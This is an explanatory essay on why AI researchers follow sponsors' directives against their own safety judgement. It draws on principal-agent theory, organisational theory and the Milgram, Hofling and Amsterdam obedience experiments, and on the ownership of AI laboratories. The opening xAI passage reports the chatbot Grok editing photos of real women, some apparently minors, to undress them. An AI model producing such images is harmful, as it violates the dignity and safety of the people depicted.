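# Why researchers follow a sponsor's orders against their own safety judgement, and when they defect

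## What does it mean to follow a sponsor against one's own judgement?

Researchers often work for organisations that cannot fund themselves. A parent company, an investor, a large customer or a government supplies the money, computers or legal permission, and may want something in return that the researchers think is dangerous. Organisation theorists, economists and social psychologists have studied parts of this situation since the 1930s, though seldom as a single subject. It has become relevant to artificial intelligence, where a few laboratories build systems that their own leaders describe as hazardous and depend on very large companies to do so.

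A recent case comes from xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, which makes the chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, found that Grok would edit photographs of real women to undress them, and some of the images appeared to show minors. In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Gold reported for CNN that, according to one unnamed source, Musk had met staff from several teams in the preceding weeks and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Another unnamed source said that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including to Musk. Around the time of the meeting, three members of xAI's small safety team publicly announced that they were leaving. Gold gives no reasons for their departures, and xAI replied to CNN only with an automated email that read "Legacy Media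 Lies".

Most of the staff stayed. Some presumably saw no need for tighter restrictions. Others may have thought the restrictions necessary but kept building the product, and this kind of conduct needs explaining. A researcher follows a sponsor against their own judgement when they hold a safety judgement (a professional view that an action carries an unacceptable risk of harm), receive a directive that conflicts with it, and comply. A researcher whom the sponsor has persuaded does not fit this definition, because their judgement has changed. The definition does not assume that the researcher is right about the risk.

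### Sponsor, management and researcher

Following a sponsor involves two relations of power that are easily confused. A sponsor directs an organisation through its board, budget and contracts, while management directs researchers through pay, assignments, promotion and the threat of dismissal. A laboratory's leaders take direction from the sponsor and give it to researchers, so they may argue with the parent company against an early release and then tell their own staff to prepare it.

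A directive can therefore fail at either level. Leaders can refuse the sponsor, and the researchers may never learn of the request. Leaders can also give in, only for the researchers to refuse to do the work. Short of refusal, a directive can be delayed or weakened. Management can also blame the investors for something it wanted all along.

A lawsuit against xAI shows why the levels need separating. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that Musk, the owner, expected proper safety testing and that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those instructions. Kim says that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. xAI and its parent SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests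 for comment. Gold's source, by contrast, says that Musk himself pushed back against safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different months and partly different hazards. Kim's complaint mentions discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, while the CNN report is about sexual images. But they assign responsibility to different people, and saying that "xAI" overrode its safety staff would hide that disagreement.

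A sponsor's power can come from ownership, money or computing power. Ownership is the most obvious source, because an owner can rearrange the organisation. In April 2023, for example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Money gives power even to an investor without a majority. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and reportedly claimed roughly 49% of its profits, which complicated OpenAI's plans to restructure until the two companies reached a provisional agreement in September 2025. Computing power gives sponsors influence because few companies own enough of it to train a leading model. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft allowed it to operate only on Azure, Microsoft's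 cloud service, and relations grew tense when OpenAI needed more than Microsoft could supply.

A customer can press its demands through a contract, as when Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over military-use agreements. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions that dispute among the company's controversies. A government can also use the law. During the Grok affair, Gold reports, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology ordered X to carry out a technical and governance review of the chatbot. That order pushed towards more caution, but any of these forms of pressure can also push towards less. Finally, a sponsor can use physical coercion. The Soviet secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he led the design of the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner. Staff at the Western AI laboratories face nothing comparable,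 which limits what one can infer about them from scientists under Stalin.

### Who owns and funds the laboratories

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Alphabet owns all of what is now Google DeepMind. DeepMind's founders once sought more independence from Google but did not get it.

OpenAI has a more divided structure. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation held 26% and Microsoft roughly 27% at the recapitalisation of October 2025. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft's share had fallen to 24% by September 2026. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists newer commitments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each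 from Nvidia and SoftBank in February, followed in November by a first instalment of about $11 billion from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price.

Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November 2026. Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders did not gain control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, though they were due to make up 14.7% and 13.7% of the company after the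 offering, according to a filing made shortly before it and reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

However, an investor's votes are a poor measure of how much Anthropic depends on it. Amazon and Google are also major cloud suppliers to Anthropic, and thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion in hand before the listing. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The share structure makes it easier for Anthropic to resist pressure from stockholders, but does much less to relieve the pressure to earn enough to pay for the computers.

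A sponsor can also depend on those it sponsors. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. A sponsor that would lose that much from a break has reason to hesitate before punishing anyone.

### Why subordinates do as they are told

Economists treat such relations as a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully observe. In a simple version, the agent chooses an action *a*, and the principal sees only a result *x* = *a* + *ε*, where *ε* is luck. The principal pays a wage *w*(*x*) that depends on the result. The agent then picks the action that maximises E[*u*(*w*(*x*))] − *c*(*a*), which is the expected benefit of the wage minus the burden of the action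 on the agent. The principal tries to find a wage schedule that makes the agent want roughly what the principal wants and still accept the job.

A laboratory has two principal-agent problems, since its leaders are the sponsor's agents and the researchers' principals. In this model, a sponsor's control is never complete because a researcher can run an extra test or find reasons why a launch is not ready. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. Rewards for meeting a launch date can therefore draw effort away from preventing accidents, which is harder to measure.

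The theory still fits safety disputes imperfectly. In the theory, an agent usually departs from instructions to save effort or gain money, but a researcher who objects on safety grounds may face more work and lose money. More seriously, most of the people a dangerous system would harm are not party to the contract, so the sponsor and researcher could align their interests perfectly and still leave the public worse off.

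Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. To accept it, that person must understand it, believe it is consistent with the organisation's purpose and, on the whole, with their own interests, and be able to carry it out. But each person also has what Barnard called a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they accept without consciously questioning them. The more the rewards of membership exceed its burdens, the wider this zone is. Colleagues help to maintain it, because those who benefit from the organisation dislike seeing its authority defied.

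Researchers might not resist a dangerous directive if it falls within Barnard's zone of indifference, the range of orders people accept without question. Most safety researchers would stop and think if told to release a model that had failed a safety test. They might not if told to finish the testing in one week instead of three, because that looks like a scheduling decision, which is well inside the zone.

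Herbert Simon, who built on Barnard in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), preferred the term "zone of acceptance" to Barnard's "zone of indifference". Indifference suggests that the subordinate does not mind, but Simon and two co-authors pointed out in *Public Administration* (1950) that a person may examine a proposal, conclude that it is wrong, and carry it out anyway. They considered this a true case of accepting authority, unlike doing something because one finds it convincing.

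In 1951 Simon gave the idea a mathematical form. The employer will choose a task *x* from an agreed set *X*, and the worker's satisfaction is *F*(*x*) + *a·w*, where *F* measures how the worker feels about the task, *w* is the wage and *a* is the weight the worker gives to money. The worker agrees to the whole set before knowing which task will come up. This is sensible if the worker feels much the same about every task in *X*, or if the wage makes up for the unpleasant ones. It goes wrong when *X* turns out to include a task neither party had in mind when they signed. AI research changes fast enough to make this a real possibility.

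In 1958 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman examined whether obedience lasts when the boss is absent, a question Barnard and Simon say little about. He distinguished three processes by which people accept influence. In compliance, they act to gain a reward or avoid a punishment, and the effect depends on surveillance. In identification, they act to maintain a valued relationship with a person or group, and the effect lasts while that relationship is on their minds. In internalisation, they accept what they are urged to think or do because it agrees with their own values, and the effect does not depend on surveillance. Kelman's "compliance" is narrower than the ordinary word, which covers following a directive for any motive.

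In 1954 Kelman played recorded interviews to first-year students at a Black college in the United States. The speaker argued that some Black colleges should remain all-Black even if segregation ended. One group heard him introduced as the head of a foundation that funded their college and would withdraw grants where students disagreed with him. Other groups heard the same case from an attractive student leader or an expert historian. Students who heard the funder agreed more when they signed a questionnaire that he would see than when they answered anonymously. The student leader's influence persisted when answers were anonymous, but it had faded when students were asked again a week or two later in a different setting. The historian's influence lasted in all these conditions. The experiment shows that a funder's threat can change what people say without changing what they think. We can't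 infer from this how a researcher would act under pressure, because Kelman measured opinions on paper and nobody had to do anything dangerous.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

People who do not accept an order can leave or complain in the hope of changing things. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where he described how members or customers respond to an organisation in decline. Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work.

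Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice, his term for complaint, although he agreed that a credible threat to leave makes managers listen. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have made the most trouble, had taken their freight elsewhere, so management kept the customers who complained least. If the same holds in a laboratory, a hot job market may reduce internal objections by drawing away the researchers most likely to raise them.

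This is only a tendency. Hirschman revised his view in 1993 after studying East Germany, where exit and voice had reinforced each other when mass emigration in 1989 helped set off mass protest. Which effect dominates among AI researchers is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether those who leave say why.

### From willing agreement to defection

Taken together, these ideas yield a range of responses that is wider than the choice between obeying and quitting.

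| Response | What the researcher does | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Willing agreement | Shares the sponsor's view of the risk | The finished work |
| Unexamined acceptance | Carries out the directive without considering its risk | The finished work |
| Silent compliance | Thinks the directive unsafe, says nothing and carries it out | The finished work |
| Compliance after voice | Objects internally, loses and carries it out | The finished work, unless the objection leaks |
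| Ceremonial compliance | Adopts a required practice in form without fully carrying it out | A policy or a completed form |
| Silent exit | Leaves without giving the reason | A departure |
| Defection | Refuses the work, resigns in protest, discloses without permission or joins a rival | Often a public dispute |

The right-hand column explains much of the difficulty of the subject. Silent compliance produces the same code and product launch as enthusiasm does. Suppose that in a team of 100, 60 agree with a release, 30 think it unsafe and say nothing, 7 object in private and then help, and 3 resign in protest. An outsider would count three dissenters, although 40 people disagreed with the release.

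Even when researchers leave, their reasons are hard to determine. The Decoder reported that former xAI employees complained of a lack of safety standards, but also that they were frustrated with the company's failure to catch up with its rivals, and that several who had left were using money from the merger with SpaceX to start their own companies. The same article includes a line about life inside xAI that describes silent compliance well, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." But the public learned of it only because somebody spoke up, and people who talk to reporters are unlikely to be representative of those who don't.

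Court cases, leaks and old archives fill some of the gap, but usually years later and only for disputes that someone thought worth pursuing. Anonymous surveys can do better because people can answer differently when they don't sign their names, as they did in Kelman's questionnaires. Psychologists have also tried a more direct method, the obedience experiment, in which the investigator gives the troubling order and watches what people do.

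## Why do people carry out instructions they believe are wrong?

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began the best-known series of obedience experiments in August 1961. For the version he published first, he recruited 40 men from in and around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, and paid each $4.50 to take part in what they thought was a study of memory. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

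Each man met a second volunteer, who was really an accountant working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper for the roles of teacher and learner, but Milgram had rigged the draw so that the real volunteer was always the teacher. The learner sat strapped to a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher tested him on pairs of words and had to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. There were 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then just "XXX". The machine was fake, but the teacher got a real 45-volt shock beforehand to convince him it worked.

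At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing more from him. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. When a teacher baulked, the experimenter had four standard replies, which psychologists call prods, and used them in a fixed order:

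1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended.

None of the 40 men in Milgram's obedience experiment stopped before 300 volts, and 26 went all the way to 450. Fourteen Yale psychology students who had read a description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that 1.2 people in 100 would go that far. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected about one in a thousand. Many of the men who obeyed sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some called the experiment stupid while carrying on. The experimenter could not punish them, and he had told them at the start that they would keep their payment whatever happened.

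### What moved obedience up and down

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most with 40 people and some with 20. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the results of 21 of them from his original data sheets, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts. So most of them disobeyed at some point, although the famous figure for obedience is 65%.

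| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, cries out (the baseline for most other versions) | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative of the teacher | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher reads the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
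| Two fellow teachers urge the teacher on | 29 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Teacher may choose the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Since some versions differed in more than one way, Haslam and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the effects. If *p* is the chance that a person goes to 450 volts, the model treats log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) as a sum of terms, one for each feature of the situation. The presence of two peers who refused had a coefficient of −2.49, which cuts the odds of full obedience to about a twelfth (e^−2.49 ≈ 0.08). Having somebody else give the shocks multiplied the odds by about nine. The experimenter's instructions had the largest effect. When he let participants choose the shock level, hardly anyone went to 450 volts.

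These estimates are less certain than they look, because several features appear in only one version of the experiment, with 20 or 40 people. For example, the setting had no reliable effect in the pooled data, even though fewer people obeyed when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport. There 19 of 40 obeyed, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. Textbooks often attribute the drop to the loss of Yale's prestige, but only 20 of 40 obeyed when Milgram repeated the Yale version with different actors. The effects of dissenting peers and of removing the instruction to increase the shocks are much larger than this sort of noise.

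American ethics committees later discouraged anyone from repeating the full procedure. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, got round the problem by stopping at 150 volts, when participants first heard the learner protest aloud. Of the people who went past that point in Milgram's version, 79% had continued to the end, so Burger could estimate what his own 70 participants would have done. In his basic condition 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's research assistant, questioned how far this was a replication at all, and it is true that Burger's participants never faced a screaming or silent learner. Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues found even higher obedience in 2015, though with lower shock levels, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?*

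Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse first, and 63% of them were still willing to continue. This seems to conflict with Milgram's 4 out of 40. But Burger used a single dissenter, who quit before the learner had complained, while Milgram used two, who quit after the learner had started demanding to be let out. Perhaps a colleague's refusal has more influence when there is a visible reason for it, or when more than one person refuses.

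### Nurses and the telephone order

Milgram's participants had never given anyone an electric shock and had no professional rules to guide them. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues ran a field experiment to test whether nurses' rules about drugs would stop them from following a dangerous order. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes and assesses the study.

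A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. He told each of them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Hospital rules forbade telephone orders, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and none of the nurses had met Dr Smith. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

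In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. So probably few of them acted against their own judgement. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed with nurses who refused, which suggests that the order fell inside what Chester Barnard called the zone of indifference, the range of orders that people accept without questioning.

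In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a version closer to ordinary hospital work. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug they also knew. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose.

Rank and Jacobson's results suggest that expertise and colleagues protect people from bad orders. A nurse who knows Valium can see for herself that the dose is dangerous and doesn't have to guess whether the doctor knows something she doesn't. A colleague can confirm that she has read the label correctly, and can make refusal feel less like a personal affront to the doctor. But the experiment changed three things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of having colleagues to consult, and 18 nurses are too few to show much about the size of either.

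A more recent simulation suggests that this reading is too optimistic. Delaloye and colleagues (2020, also summarised by Simply Psychology) had 48 hospital teams treat a simulated child in need of resuscitation. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment. Half the teams followed the order, even though they had both training and colleagues. Obedience was more common where team members challenged one another poorly and where the actor behaved more hierarchically.

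A sense of responsibility may also matter. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent 500 registered nurses questionnaires about real orders they had thought potentially harmful. Nurses who had refused felt more personal responsibility than those who had complied, according to JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos. But the nurses were answering from memory, and those who had refused had good reason to remember feeling responsible.

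### What people expect of themselves

Neither Milgram nor Hofling gave participants an obvious way to report the person in charge. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) did so in *To defy or not to defy*. At VU University in Amsterdam, an experimenter asked each of 149 students for the names of a few fellow students. He then described an earlier study in Rome that had isolated people from all sight and sound. He said the participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and when two asked to stop, he had refused because stopping would have spoiled the data. He now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive.

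He asked the student to write an enthusiastic message recommending the study to the friends they had just named. It had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and could not mention the bad effects. He left the student alone for three minutes to think it over, then for seven more in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a university research committee. The student could use a form to report the study anonymously.

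| Response | What 149 students did | What 138 others predicted of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 76.5% | 3.6% |
| Refused | 14.1% | 31.9% |
| Reported the study | 9.4% | 64.5% |

Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had also written the message, so 123 of the 149 did what the experimenter asked. The group making predictions expected others to obey more often than they would themselves, but still expected only 18.8% of average students to obey. Bocchiaro and colleagues found no significant difference in personality among those who obeyed, refused and reported, but warned that they could easily have missed one because so few students refused or reported.

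Knowing about obedience research doesn't seem to make people more modest about how they would behave. In a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues, also described in Simply Psychology's review, 414 adults predicted what they would do in Milgram's experiment. The researchers told half of them that 65% of the original participants had continued to the highest shock, but this made no significant difference to their predictions.

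People are less willing to carry out some unethical requests than the Amsterdam result, about three-quarters, might suggest. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), participants were told to make increasingly hostile comments to a man each time he failed a task, and only 30% kept going. The insults immediately hurt someone who had done nothing to deserve them, while the message in Amsterdam would do harm only later, and only if the committee approved the study and a friend signed up. That difference may explain some of the gap, and the Amsterdam case looks more like the decisions researchers face.

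### Surrendered responsibility or a shared cause?

Milgram's own explanation, in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), was that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes. They still care about doing the job properly but no longer feel responsible for how it affects others.

Some of the Amsterdam students talked this way. One said, "It was expected of me, that's why I continued", whereas those who refused spoke of their responsibility towards their friends. Yet such remarks could be excuses people thought of afterwards. The theory also doesn't easily explain the results in the table of Milgram's variations. If teachers had handed responsibility to the experimenter, it is not obvious why so many took it back when the learner sat in the same room. Milgram answered that the agentic state can be incomplete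 and that strain can break it. This may be right, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because nobody can measure the state separately from the obedience it is meant to explain.

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) have proposed a rival theory, engaged followership, which holds that people carry out harmful instructions because they identify with the authority's goal and think it worth the harm. On this account, Milgram's participants believed they were helping science, and continued as long as that seemed more important than the learner's pain. In Herbert Kelman's terms, they were acting from identification rather than fear of punishment. In 2012, Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith asked psychologists and students to rate how strongly participants in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner.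 Obedience was higher in the versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter. These ratings were guesses by outsiders half a century later, so they are weak evidence about what the participants felt.

The experimenter's prods provide a better test of whether people obey because they defer to orders. If they do, the fourth prod, "You have no other choice, you must go on", should work best because it is a bare order, while "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to a shared purpose. In 2011 Burger and two colleagues reviewed the recordings of his replication and found that no participant who heard the fourth prod continued.

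This is weaker evidence against blind obedience than it looks, because the experimenter used the prods in order, so only people who had already resisted the first three heard the fourth. Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Megan Birney avoided this problem in 2014 by giving each participant only one kind of prod. Participants had to choose insulting words to describe photographs of groups of people, starting with groups that most people dislike and moving on to ones that nearly everyone finds pleasant. They kept going longer when the prod appealed to the needs of science than when it was an order. The result supports engaged followership, though choosing insulting words for a photograph is very different from appearing to electrocute a man.

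Other evidence fits Reicher and Haslam's theory less well. When Milgram let teachers pick the shock level, only one of 40 went to 450 volts, so enthusiasm for science did not lead people to hurt the learner without clear instructions. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recordings of interviews made straight after Milgram's sessions and found that only a minority of obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment. More of them said they had trusted that the learner was not really coming to harm. Reicher and Haslam replied that trusting the experimenter is part of identifying with him. That is plausible, but a theory that counts trust, enthusiasm and a sense of duty all as identification risks being able to explain any result.

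Engaged followership is still the better explanation of how people respond to the prods. The evidence suggests that people need an instruction to start doing harm, and a reason they can respect to continue once they have doubts. At that stage, a command without a reason mostly reminds them that they can refuse.

### Did the participants believe it?

If many teachers had guessed that the shocks were fake, their obedience would tell us little. Milgram wrote in 1963 that, with few exceptions, they were convinced the shocks were real. They rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But in his follow-up questionnaire, only 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. Another 24% had doubts but thought the shocks were probably real.

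Participants who doubted the shocks were real may have inflated Milgram's obedience figures. In 2020 Gina Perry and three colleagues published for the first time an archived analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not.

Milgram's defenders can say that anyone who has just gone to 450 volts has a strong motive to claim they never believed the shocks were real. In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King removed that doubt by having students give real shocks to a puppy. Twenty of the 26 students went to the end. Disbelief cannot explain that result, though the experiment was small and people may care less about a puppy than a man.

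The other serious complaint, made by Haslam and colleagues, is that the tapes show the experimenter often going beyond the four scripted prods. Some people whom Milgram counted as obedient may therefore have refused four times and then given in to a fifth or sixth argument. The headline figure of 65% partly measures how persistent the actor playing the experimenter was. Burger's replication only partly answers this complaint, because it ended at 150 volts, before most of the arguing would have started. The differences between versions of the experiment remain, but these problems are a reason not to treat 65% as a constant of human nature.

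### How far this applies to researchers

Milgram listed reasons his experiment produced so much obedience. The conflict arose within minutes, the participant had no one to discuss it with, and the situation was so new that no clear standards applied. By contrast, a researcher at an AI laboratory who objects to a release may have months to think, colleagues who understand the problem, and written safety policies to cite. They also know far more about the hazard than a postal clerk in Milgram's experiment knew about electric shocks. If they resign, another company may well hire them.

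All of this should make resistance easier, but a researcher who disobeys may lose a salary, unvested shares and the chance to influence the next decision, while Milgram's participants could disobey without losing anything. Having more time may also help less than one would hope. The Amsterdam students had ten minutes alone and a form for reporting the experimenter, and most still wrote the message. Nobody has tested what happens over ten months. People might work up the nerve to object, or they might get used to each small step before the next.

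Expert knowledge helps people judge an order to the extent that it gives a clear answer. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could compare the order with a dose they knew. Researchers have no such number for a new AI model, and equally qualified colleagues may think the risk acceptable. In that position, researchers resemble Hofling's nurses more than their training would suggest, because they can always suppose that the people in charge know something they don't. Sometimes that will be true, and deferring will be right. Milgram's experiments are a poor guide here because he designed them so that continuing was plainly wrong.

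In some respects, a research laboratory discourages refusal more than Milgram's experiment did. The people a dangerous system might hurt are not nearby, and nobody knows who they are. The work is also divided among people who prepare data, run tests and approve the launch. When someone else gave the shocks, 37 of Milgram's 40 participants went along to the end. But dividing the work also creates many points at which a person could refuse, and if dissenting peers matter as much as Milgram's figures suggest, two people refusing openly could change what the others do.

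Engaged followership predicts that an appeal to a laboratory's mission would move safety researchers more than a threat, since many of them joined because they believe in that mission. "We have to release this to stay at the frontier, or less careful companies will set the pace" works in the same way as "The experiment requires that you continue." Researchers would be more likely to refuse a direct order from an investor if it came without such a justification. None of these experiments tested this prediction on professional researchers.

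Finally, researchers who sincerely expect to resign if their employer crosses a red line may not do so. Most of the Amsterdam students who only read about the experiment expected to report it, but fewer than one in ten of those who took part did. People may be more likely to stick to a red line they have announced publicly or agreed with colleagues than to a private intention, because abandoning it would be embarrassing. The Amsterdam experiment did not test this, because the students who took part had made no such promise beforehand.

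## What makes a subordinate organisation comply willingly, in form only, or not at all?

Milgram's participants dealt with the experimenter once and then went home. A laboratory may depend on the same parent company for a decade, so its leaders have to consider what refusing an order will cost them later. In a simple economic model, an organisation complies with a directive when

*pF* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the sponsor detects a refusal, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *c* is the cost of complying, including the amount the organisation's leaders would pay to avoid a risk they think the directive creates.

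Suppose a parent company tells its laboratory to move 50 people from safety research to product work, but the laboratory's leaders could quietly leave them where they are. Suppose also that complying would cost the leaders $30 million, and that the parent would cut the computing budget by $100 million if it caught them disobeying. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected penalty is $20 million, so they ignore the directive. If the parent starts making spot checks and the chance rises to 0.4, the expected penalty is $40 million and they comply. The break-even chance of detection is *c*/*F*, the cost of complying divided by the penalty, which is 0.3 here.

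This leaves out whether the leaders think the parent has any right to give the order. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, describes legitimacy as the view that an organisation is entitled to have its rules obeyed. Let *L* be the value the leaders place on respecting that right. They now comply when

*pF* + *L* > *c*

If *L* is 20, they comply even without the spot checks, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. The break-even chance of detection falls to 0.1. But *L* can be negative if the leaders believe the parent has forfeited its right to direct them. If *L* is −20, the break-even chance rises to 0.5, and the spot checks no longer secure compliance.

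The leaders can also pretend to comply, for example by renaming the safety group a product team and letting it carry on as before. Suppose the paperwork means a loss of 5 and being caught means a loss of 100. If the paperwork reduces the chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.1, the expected loss from pretending is 5 + (0.1 × 100) = 15.

| How the leaders see the parent | Full compliance (30 − *L*) | Compliance in form only | Quiet refusal |
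|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (*L* = 20) | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Neither (*L* = 0) | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| Illegitimate (*L* = −20) | 50 | 15 | 40 |

With these numbers, the threat of a penalty is enough to stop the leaders from ignoring the directive, but they genuinely comply only if they consider the parent legitimate. A parent they consider neither legitimate nor illegitimate could still get genuine compliance by inspecting more closely, because pretending leaves the leaders worse off than obeying once the chance of being caught exceeds 0.25.

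The model assumes that enough money will buy any concession, but a red line that the leaders mean makes *c* so large that no penalty is sufficient. Open refusal also differs from quiet refusal because it is certain to be detected, so its consequences depend on whether the sponsor will actually impose the penalty.

Nobody has measured these quantities in a dispute over AI safety. Most of the research on sponsors and subordinates concerns business strategy, and much of it relies on self-reported attitudes. It is more useful for showing what raises or lowers legitimacy than for predicting what a laboratory would do if told to release a dangerous system.

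### Fair process and unwelcome decisions

In the early 1990s, W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne asked 63 heads of subsidiaries in multinational companies what made them carry out or defy head-office strategy. As they report in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Making Global Strategies Work*, the managers first listed bonuses, monitoring and punishment, then added that these were not very motivating and were easy to dodge. They had much more to say about how head office reached its decisions. From the interviews, Kim and Mauborgne drew five criteria of a fair process:

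- head office knows the subsidiary's local situation;
- the two sides discuss the strategy while it is being made;
- head office treats its subsidiaries consistently;
- a subsidiary can legitimately challenge head office's views and decisions;
- head office explains its final decision.

Managers who thought head office did not understand their market felt entitled to disobey it. One called failing to follow head office's strategy "a blessing in disguise" because its decisions were "based on air".

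Kim and Mauborgne (1993), in *Procedural Justice, Attitudes, and Subsidiary Top Management Compliance*, surveyed subsidiary managers at two points in time. Managers who considered the decision-making process fair complied more. Part of the effect was direct, and part came through greater commitment to the company, trust in head office and satisfaction with the outcome. The effects were stronger in global industries, where a company's national units depend on one another, than in industries where each national business largely runs itself. A laboratory that relies on its parent for computers and puts its models into the parent's products is closer to the global case.

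Kim and Mauborgne distinguished compulsory execution, which satisfies the letter of a decision, from voluntary execution, which goes beyond what the job formally requires. They also compared managers who had received favourable decisions with those who had received unfavourable ones. According to the notes to their MIT Sloan Management Review article, the effect of fair process on trust, commitment and compulsory execution differed significantly between the two groups. They interpret this as a "cushion of support", in which a fair process softens an unwelcome result. They found no significant difference for voluntary execution, so fair process seems to have encouraged extra effort about equally whether or not managers liked the decision.

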